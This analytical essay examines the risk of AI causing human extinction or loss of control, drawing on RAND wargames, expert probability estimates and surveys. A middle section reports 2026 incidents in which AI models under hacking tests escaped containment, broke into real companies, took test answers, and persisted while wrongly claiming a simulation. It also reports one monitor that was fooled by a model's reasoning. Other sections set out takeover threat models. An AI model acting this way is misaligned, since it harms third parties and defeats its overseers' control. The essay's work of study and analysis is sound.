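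Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce 8.2 billion people to 3,000, a disease could spare only about one person in 2.7 million. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, so an AI would have to find and kill them separately. RAND could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but "cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer's article makes the slightly stronger claim that pandemics are a plausible extinction threat.

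Deliberately altering the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but deliberate overheating might leave nowhere. Being scattered helps people survive bombs and diseases, but it wouldn't help if the whole Earth were uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

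The authors also warn that a catastrophe could cause extinction indirectly, by leaving a small, impoverished population that might be large enough to recover but too weak to survive the next natural disaster.

They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to deceive people or win their help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Without the fourth, an AI that killed most of the people who run power stations and data centres would probably stop running before it could kill everyone else.

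It takes less for humanity to lose control of AI than for AI to kill everyone. According to Axios, before humanity could lose control, AI systems would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The list does not include a goal of killing everyone or the ability to manage without human workers.

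### Attacking humanity and ruling it

RAND imagines an AI that attacks while people can still notice and stop it. An AI that had already taken over would control the physical systems and would no longer need to hide. If it had also waited until robots could maintain its machines, as Yudkowsky and Soares think it might, it would have all of RAND's four requirements except the objective.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a similar criticism. It argues that whoever controls a population can easily kill it, since past regimes committed genocide with simple technology. It adds that an AI in charge would not need to hurry, because it could have billions of years.

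This is a good answer to RAND's point about isolated survivors. An island community might survive a pandemic, but it could hardly hide from a hostile ruler for centuries. The comparison with genocide is less helpful for understanding motive, because the people who carried out genocides wanted their victims dead. And an AI so secure that it could wait a billion years would have little reason to kill people for its own safety.

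RAND also found that extinction was not plausible in its three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". That finding does not cover the possibility Soares stresses, that an AI already ruling the Earth could make it uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal.

### Why a ruling AI might kill people

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023 for readers who hoped that an AI with a whole solar system to mine would leave the Earth alone. He answers that an indifferent AI would mine the asteroids and also use the Earth's plants and animals, as long as it got more energy from them than it spent collecting it. He recalls a calculation that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there, which, if correct, would make the biosphere a small source of energy.

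Soares's point about the sun is stronger. An AI that surrounded the sun with machines to capture its energy would leave the Earth to freeze, even if it never touched anyone. Paul Christiano thinks a ruined climate is a more plausible side effect, because rapidly growing industry could make the planet unlivable long before anyone could enclose the sun. Soares's other argument is that people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it.

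Some readers point out that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that humans can't yet turn a cow's parts into anything more useful than a cow. Horse numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, which was a better replacement, and the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. An AI could keep humans for the same reason, but only if it cared about them, and Soares thinks making it care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

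The example also supports his critics, because horses did not go extinct when they lost most of their economic value, even though humans were only moderately fond of them.

### The price of sparing them

In the first reply to Soares's essay, Christiano argued that a powerful AI civilisation could guard against humanity using less than a trillionth of its resources. He also guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. On that estimate, killing people would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

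Christiano points out that people would give up much more than a trillionth of humanity's income (about $100 a year) to protect the environment, or out of respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI cared about humans even that much, it would have no reason to kill them for their resources. He thinks preferences form in messy ways, so an AI might well end up with a slight concern for the civilisation that created it.

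An AI that cares slightly about humans might still treat them badly. A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* argues that an AI which inherited "a sliver of kindness" from humans could resemble anyone from Buddha to Stalin. Christiano's argument requires only slight kindness, but that kindness must not be outweighed by another goal, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

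People might also survive through a bargain. In the more exotic proposals, an AI might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive, or it might take part in "acausal trade", in which parties who can never communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would do. Soares accepts that an AI might sell records of human brains to aliens, but he doubts that people who ask why AI would kill them have this in mind. A simpler bargain is possible early on, because an AI that still needs people to repair its machines has a reason to keep them alive and on its side, at least until robots can replace them.

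Even so, Christiano thought billions of deaths about as likely as not if AI took over. His main worry was a war between AI systems. A delay of a few days to protect the Earth would hardly matter to an AI that controlled everything, but it could make a competing AI lose the war, so none of the competitors could risk it. Soares expects one system to win too quickly for there to be a long struggle over resources.

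Christiano also feared a takeover by relatively weak AI, which might threaten or kill large numbers of people because it had no safer way to win. A weak AI therefore has more reason to kill people, since they pose a greater threat to it, but also more reason to keep them alive, since it depends on them more.

Soares conceded that he had not thought much about these possibilities. He wrote that he was not arguing "with high confidence" against a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, which is a much weaker position than "everyone dies". One commenter objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the stars, so a warning of near-certain death would deceive them if it were false. Soares denied misleading anyone, saying that he would "count pretty squarely" as death every future for humanity that he found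 plausible.

### Greenblatt's one in four

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He expects such a takeover to kill about 50 per cent of people, averaged over all the possible outcomes.

Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk to AI-driven industrial growth. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and an 80 per cent chance that a slight reason would be enough. Together these give about a 70 per cent chance that the AI would keep people alive for that reason (0.85 × 0.8). A slight reason might not be enough if the AI were very impatient, were competing with others, or never got round to such a minor priority. After also allowing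 for AI systems that care a good deal about people or don't want rapid growth, he estimates a 15 per cent chance that industrial growth kills everyone.

He adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction because the AI wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition. If industry does not kill everyone, he gives a 5 per cent chance that the takeover itself does. Treating the three causes as independent gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22 per cent, which is close to his rounded figure of 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 points and brings the average share of people killed to roughly half.

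The result depends heavily on the first number, the 85 per cent chance that AI would care even a little. One reader who agreed with the structure of the argument could not put that chance above 10 to 15 per cent. At 12.5 per cent, the chance that slight concern protects people from industry falls from about 70 per cent to 10. Nobody has measured either number, and the two men based their estimates on the same few considerations.

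In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin expects an AI takeover to kill either almost everyone or very few people. He compares it to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He thinks people would fight back if the oceans began to boil, so an AI would have to exterminate them or lose. He expects hospitals, armies and power grids to hold the death toll down until they fail, after which it would soar. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would give up by sparing people, because today's models tend to defy humans when they lapse into a deluded or malicious persona.

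Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in a kind of zoo. He gives an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of humanity, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer. He concludes that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. The calculation works if every takeover falls into the first two groups and those in the second kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 89 per cent. But this leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the average would be 33 ÷ 47, or 70 per cent. Levin has good reasons for expecting few intermediate death tolls, but they don't show that a takeover with almost no deaths is impossible.

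### From takeover to extinction

Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the probability of an AI takeover at 20 per cent, and the probability of extinction if a takeover happens at 30 per cent. The probability of a takeover that causes extinction is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, and the probability of a takeover that leaves survivors is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent. The table shows how these results change if the person changes only the 30 per cent figure.

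| Chance of extinction, given takeover | Takeover and extinction | Takeover with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 30% | 6% | 14% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

The probabilities of the two outcomes always add up to 20 per cent, so a different view of whether AI would spare people can change the estimated risk of extinction ninefold without changing the estimated risk of takeover. Someone who thought takeover 60 per cent likely, but extinction only 10 per cent likely after it, would also arrive at 6 per cent for extinction, despite being far more worried about losing control and far more hopeful about surviving it. The 6 per cent leaves out the risk that people could use AI to kill everyone without any takeover.

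### What Christiano meant by doom

In 2023 Christiano published separate estimates for several events that people call doom. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, with 15 points for takeover by systems that people build and 7 for takeover by smarter systems that those systems build later. He gave a 20 per cent probability that most people die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. He attributed 11 of those 20 points to takeover and 9 to other causes, such as more destructive wars.

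He gave his highest figure, 46 per cent, to the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in the same ten years. That is the sum of the 22 per cent for takeover, the 9 per cent for mass death from other causes, and 15 per cent for other failures such as a permanent dystopia. He told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures".

None of these figures is the probability that everyone dies. By "most people" Christiano meant more than half. Dividing 11 by 22 suggests that a takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing most people within the ten years, which matches his reply to Soares. The chance of extinction would be lower, but he did not say by how much. He also used the phrase "most people" in his 2026 statement.

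TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* was less careful. It reported in 2023 that one of ChatGPT's creators thought there was a 50 per cent chance of doom. On the podcast it was reporting, Christiano had given "something like a 10-20% chance" of a takeover that left many or most people dead. He had separately mentioned a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. That is close to his 46 per cent estimate for a ruined future, more than half of which involves no takeover. Readers who thought he meant a 50 per cent chance that everyone would die overestimated his figure by a factor of at least two and a half, since he gave only 20 per cent even to the death of most people.

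### Facts and definitions

Researchers could agree on what an AI had done to every person on Earth and still classify the outcome differently. If an AI killed nearly everyone but kept 10,000 people in a comfortable enclosure, neither RAND nor Greenblatt would count this as extinction, but Levin puts it in the same group as extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) would call it "omnicidal", a word it uses for events that kill "all or almost all humans".

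Definitions of death differ too. Greenblatt counts people as alive if they willingly have their minds copied into computers, and as dead if an AI rewires their brains into those of very different people without their consent. If the last humans all chose to become software, he would therefore not consider humanity extinct, even though no living human body would remain. Soares would not accept an AI's improved imitation of humanity as survival. Someone who says that AI "kills everyone" may be using any of these definitions, and more evidence about AI would not settle which one is right.

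Other disagreements are about facts. One is whether AI systems will be able to run mines, chip factories and power stations without people. Another is whether training would leave a powerful system with slight concern for humans or none. A third is whether one system would win quickly or several would fight over the Earth while people still lived on it. The first is the easiest to track, because anyone can check how many workers those industries still need. Today's models offer limited evidence about what training makes AI systems care about. Nobody has observed a struggle between superintelligences, and by the time anyone could, it would probably be too late to act on what they learned.

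## What has been observed of each danger so far

Nobody has yet observed an AI system trying to wipe out humanity, or a ruler using one to make himself impossible to remove. In 2026, AI systems under test broke into companies that had nothing to do with the tests, and political campaigns and armed forces made serious use of AI. These events were far less severe than the outcomes people fear. Some are well documented, while accounts of others rely on anonymous sources.

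### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software. It had weakened their usual refusals for the test and tried to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models reached the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI has since deactivated.

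*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police about the attack before it knew whose models were responsible. Its staff were already containing the attack when OpenAI, whose security team had also noticed something odd, contacted them. The models had also used four accounts on other services, but the immediate damage was limited.

Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of AI escaping human control, but the models escaped only in a loose sense, because people could still stop them and did. In the chain of steps that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, the models affected the real world and spread to other companies' systems, but they did not defeat the attempts to stop them. They also depended on OpenAI's computers and had no power over farms, factories or weapons, so they lacked at least two of RAND's four requirements for causing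 extinction.

The incident is much better evidence about how trouble starts. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, so they got past a barrier to reach the answers. Russell's coffee-fetching robot resists being switched off for the same kind of reason. Nobody at OpenAI had invited this behaviour, whereas a sceptic could say that researchers had invited the similar behaviour they saw earlier in staged experiments.

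### How Anthropic changed its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it identified its target as real.

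Anthropic gave Congress much the same explanation. Its letter called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a list of complaints by the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company later backed away from the letter, and Dario Amodei has accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

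By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both poor security and two faults in the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September it added that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, and had widened its search to roughly 481 million records without finding anything else as serious.

Anthropic changed its mind after experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence they saw. If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought its target was fake, strong hints that the target was real should have stopped it. They made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the work that led up to it, were much more likely to recognise a real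 system. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they had been reckless about possible harm.

| Model | What it did during the test | What Anthropic found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it | It attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised this |
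| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, while maintaining that it was in a simulation | It mostly carried on when the signs of reality were clearer |
| Internal research model | Attacked a real company, then stopped on realising this | It carried on in most of the replays |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

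In its July account, Anthropic presented the internal model's decision to stop as a sign that newer models behave better. The replays of that model cast particular doubt on this interpretation because they make the decision look partly like luck.

A separate case is even harder to blame on a faulty set-up, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in all, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 19 actions included attempts to create fake identities online.

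How common such behaviour is depends on the situations examined. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But when its researchers built a test that a model could solve only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, though only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Neither the search nor the test gives a good estimate for an agent doing ordinary office work, because most of the runs searched gave a model little reason to misbehave and the test gave it a strong one.

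Anthropic emphasises how narrow the behaviour was. Each run involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to hide its actions or pursued anything except the task. The safeguards on customer versions would also have blocked most of the attacks. But one kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. For the risk of losing control, this is more troubling than the break-in itself, because a monitor that can be misled by a model's honest mistake is unlikely to stop a model that deceives deliberately.

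### Security failure or misalignment?

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that OpenAI's agent had run amok and thought it had simply cheated. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents (*AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). He admitted that alignment looked harder than his own work, and thought better security might be the more attainable place to start.

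That is good practical advice. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if it had cut the tests off from the internet as it intended. OpenAI's experience is less reassuring, because it had isolated its test and still failed to contain the models. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, thinks the number of attackers also matters. People built today's defences to stop human intruders, and she expects 10,000 AI agents working together to find a way through eventually.

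Woodward and those who speak of misalignment mostly agree about what happened. A model that robs another company to pass a test is misaligned in the usual sense, even though it is obeying an instruction, because its makers did not want it to do that. These models showed no sign of being misaligned in the sense of having secret goals of their own. The letter to Congress denied that there was evidence of "misaligned goals", and Anthropic's later findings support it on that narrow point.

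The incidents therefore unevenly support the argument that AI could cause human extinction. They show that an ordinary goal can lead a capable system to seek access it wasn't given, but not that training produces systems with lasting aims that conflict with human survival.

### What METR and the employees concluded

On 14 August Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough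 to cause one. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

They also called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

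METR had much better access for its November review of a related danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The two reviews are the best outside evidence that today's models are not about to cause a catastrophe. They are poor evidence about next year's models, because they attribute the low risk mainly to a lack of ability, which every AI company is working to overcome.

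Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the article, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had trouble containing or controlling them in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

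According to Fortune, Samuel Marks wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees see more of the evidence, so their concern deserves some weight. But "many employees" could mean fifty or a thousand, and outsiders can't examine the unreleased models. The Axios report is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are alarmed, but only indirect evidence of danger.

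Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That might protect the public from a system nobody can control, but it would give a few executives exclusive use of the most powerful AI in the world, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

### Chatbots that change political opinions

The best measurements of a danger to the political order concern persuasion. Two large studies appeared in December 2025, in *Science* and *Nature*. In the first, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people a chatbot had tried to persuade with those of people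 it had not.

A typical conversation with a model shifted opinions by about nine points. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the shift rose to about 16 points, and to 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. Special training increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less, which is surprising because much of the worry about AI propaganda has been about messages designed for one person.

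In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later, so a nine-point shift would have shrunk to between three and four points. That is a large lasting effect for a single conversation of about nine minutes, but a campaign could not rely on conversations held in the spring to win votes in the autumn.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About 30 per cent of the most persuasive version's checkable claims were wrong, compared with 16 per cent on average. This inaccuracy supports Harari's fear for the shared basis of fact more directly than the size of the opinion shifts does.

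In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters before real elections. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. Each participant talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of video advertisements in earlier campaigns. The chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was around ten points. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting the right-wing candidate made more false claims.

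These findings are much cleaner than those about the containment incidents, because the researchers assigned people to conversations at random. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and most voters haven't. Suppose a campaign persuaded 5 per cent of the electorate to have the conversation, and 4 per cent of those people switched from one candidate to the other. Then 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2 per cent of voters, would switch, changing the winning margin by 0.4 points. That could decide a very close election, but the loser could respond with their own chatbot and try again at the next election. The danger to self-government would be much greater if one party controlled the chatbots that everybody used.

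### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 mostly used AI to make advertisements rather than to hold conversations. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (November 2026) that spending on such advertisements was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is so large largely because the 2024 figure was so small. If $187 million is 3,000 times the 2024 total, that total was only about $62,000. About 90 per cent of the 2026 advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

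Campaigns paid the $187 million to promote the advertisements, so it is a poor guide to how many of them were deceptive. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 per cent of which did not disclose it.

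None of these figures measures whether the advertisements changed votes. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them, or show them to randomly chosen people. Past research suggests modest effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people and found that an advertisement changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points on average. AI may make advertisements cheaper to produce without making them more convincing.

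Fakes could still affect trust more than votes. A voter who has seen one convincing fake has a reason to doubt the next genuine recording, and a politician caught on tape can now claim the recording is fake. The spending figures show that campaigns now have the means to cause this damage on a large scale, but it is unknown whether they did in 2026.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Journalists citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

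Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

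Outdated intelligence can lead to deadly strikes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed old maps and databases that nobody had corrected. The same could have happened in Minab even if officers had chosen every target by hand. But AI may have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had less than half an hour per target to notice that a building had become a school. Palantir's denial doesn't rule this out, because it could happen even if the software had no faults.

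Minab is the only case from 2026 in which AI may have contributed to a large number of deaths, and it is also the case whose cause is least clear. It resembles the decay that Hartzog and Silbey describe, in which officials formally make the decisions but can't explain them afterwards. But governments hid embarrassing wartime investigations long before they used AI, so the silence about Minab doesn't show that nobody in the Pentagon knows what went wrong.

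### Whether observed harm is the right test

Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to harms that resemble those of earlier technologies, and there are good reasons to do so. Governments can identify the victims of such harms, see whether a remedy helps them, and drop it if it doesn't, none of which is possible with extinction. In response to the break-ins, the security experts Hall interviewed wanted tighter oversight, which would be worth having even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. And if no experience could count against a warning, governments would have no way to tell when they had done enough.

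People who fear extinction answer that no one will ever observe it, because anyone who looks at the record will find that humanity has survived so far, however high the risk is. The record is also too short to be reassuring. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If AI had carried a 16 per cent chance of killing everyone in each of the four years since then, humanity would still have had about a 50 per cent chance (0.84⁴) of surviving all four.

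Those who fear a permanent AI-backed dictatorship can give the same reply, since that has never happened either. Mild forms of both dangers have now occurred, but the worst forms remain predictions. People often conclude that the political danger is the serious one because deepfakes and wrongful benefit decisions are real, while human extinction is hypothetical. They are comparing the mildest form of one danger with the worst form of the other.

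Nuclear engineers can partly judge the risk of disasters that have not happened. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied malfunctions at power stations and estimated, for each one, the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed and let the reactor core be damaged. It records the event as a "precursor" if that chance was at least one in a million. This lets it learn from near misses without waiting for a meltdown or treating every broken pump as seriously as one.

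METR attempts something similar for AI by reviewing what prevented a catastrophe and how far anyone can rely on it. But nuclear engineers know which pumps and valves have to fail for an accident to happen, and they have decades of data on how often each one does. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI company's safeguards, or for the courts and officials who keep a ruler from taking absolute power. No existing method can determine whether the break-in at Hugging Face had a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming a disaster.

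## What expert estimates of extinction do and do not show

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI rely on expert opinion because there are no decades of failure records like those nuclear engineers can use. The estimates range from well below 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent, partly because researchers have asked different people about different outcomes.

### The surveys of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers given in May and June 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years, but did not ask about extinction.

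If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert (the one in the middle when the answers are in order) put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people by 2100 at 2 per cent. The figure rises to 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. Such a catastrophe could still leave over 7 billion people alive. Extinction would also count as one, so an expert who answers consistently can't rate extinction as more likely than such a catastrophe, and may rate it as far less likely.

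The same experts thought political damage more likely. The median expert saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The comparable figure for the mass-death catastrophe was 5 per cent by 2050. But countries can recover from authoritarian rule, and some might become authoritarian for reasons other than AI, so the 25 per cent is not an estimate of permanent AI-backed dictatorship.

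Other alarming estimates from 2026 concern disasters much smaller than extinction. In the survey of 272 experts that found no single dominant worry, the experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts. According to the University of Queensland (2026), a "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy, or financial losses of $100 billion, which is less than the roughly $125 billion of damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005.

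### Five per cent of what?

The figure journalists quote most often, a 5 per cent chance of extinction, comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts randomly assigned some of them to one of three versions of a question, each asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

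The 5 per cent therefore covers extinction and permanent disempowerment together, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone. Someone who thought extinction impossible and permanent disempowerment 5 per cent likely would give the same answer as someone who thought the reverse.

| Cause and period in the question | People who answered | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
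| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The first two rows can't both be right. Losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to disaster, since people could also use AI to build weapons. Every disaster in the second row therefore belongs in the first row too:

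P(disaster from AI advances) = P(disaster from loss of control) + P(disaster from AI advances in some other way).

The risk of extinction from AI overall can't be lower than the risk from loss of control alone, yet the median estimates were 5 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question. But the groups were random samples of the same researchers, and given how widely the answers varied, a gap this large between the means would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. A smaller survey in 2022 also found medians of 5 and 10 per cent.

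The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this mistake in 1983. They told people about Linda, a clever woman who cared about social justice, and most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Extra detail makes a story easier to believe even though it makes the story less probable. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may have had the same effect by giving researchers a particular disaster to imagine.

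Other changes of wording had larger effects. The researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give it the same chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

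So the difference between 5 and 10 per cent means very little. But whichever wording was used, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This is good evidence that the worry was common among people who publish AI research, not just among a few famous names.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same question. The models were trained on human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about p(doom), and many were trained on much the same text, so their answers are better evidence of what people have written than of what will happen.

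Lists of individual estimates have the same problem with definitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01 per cent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's as 99.9 per cent, but it also includes Paul Christiano's 46 per cent, which covers much more than extinction.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the risk of human extinction and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert at 3 per cent (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Both figures are for extinction alone, but the tournament included few AI experts, and the statistical uncertainty around their median runs from about 0.5 to 10 per cent.

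The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it recruited 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried half were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read each other's best arguments, discussed them, and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change somebody's mind.

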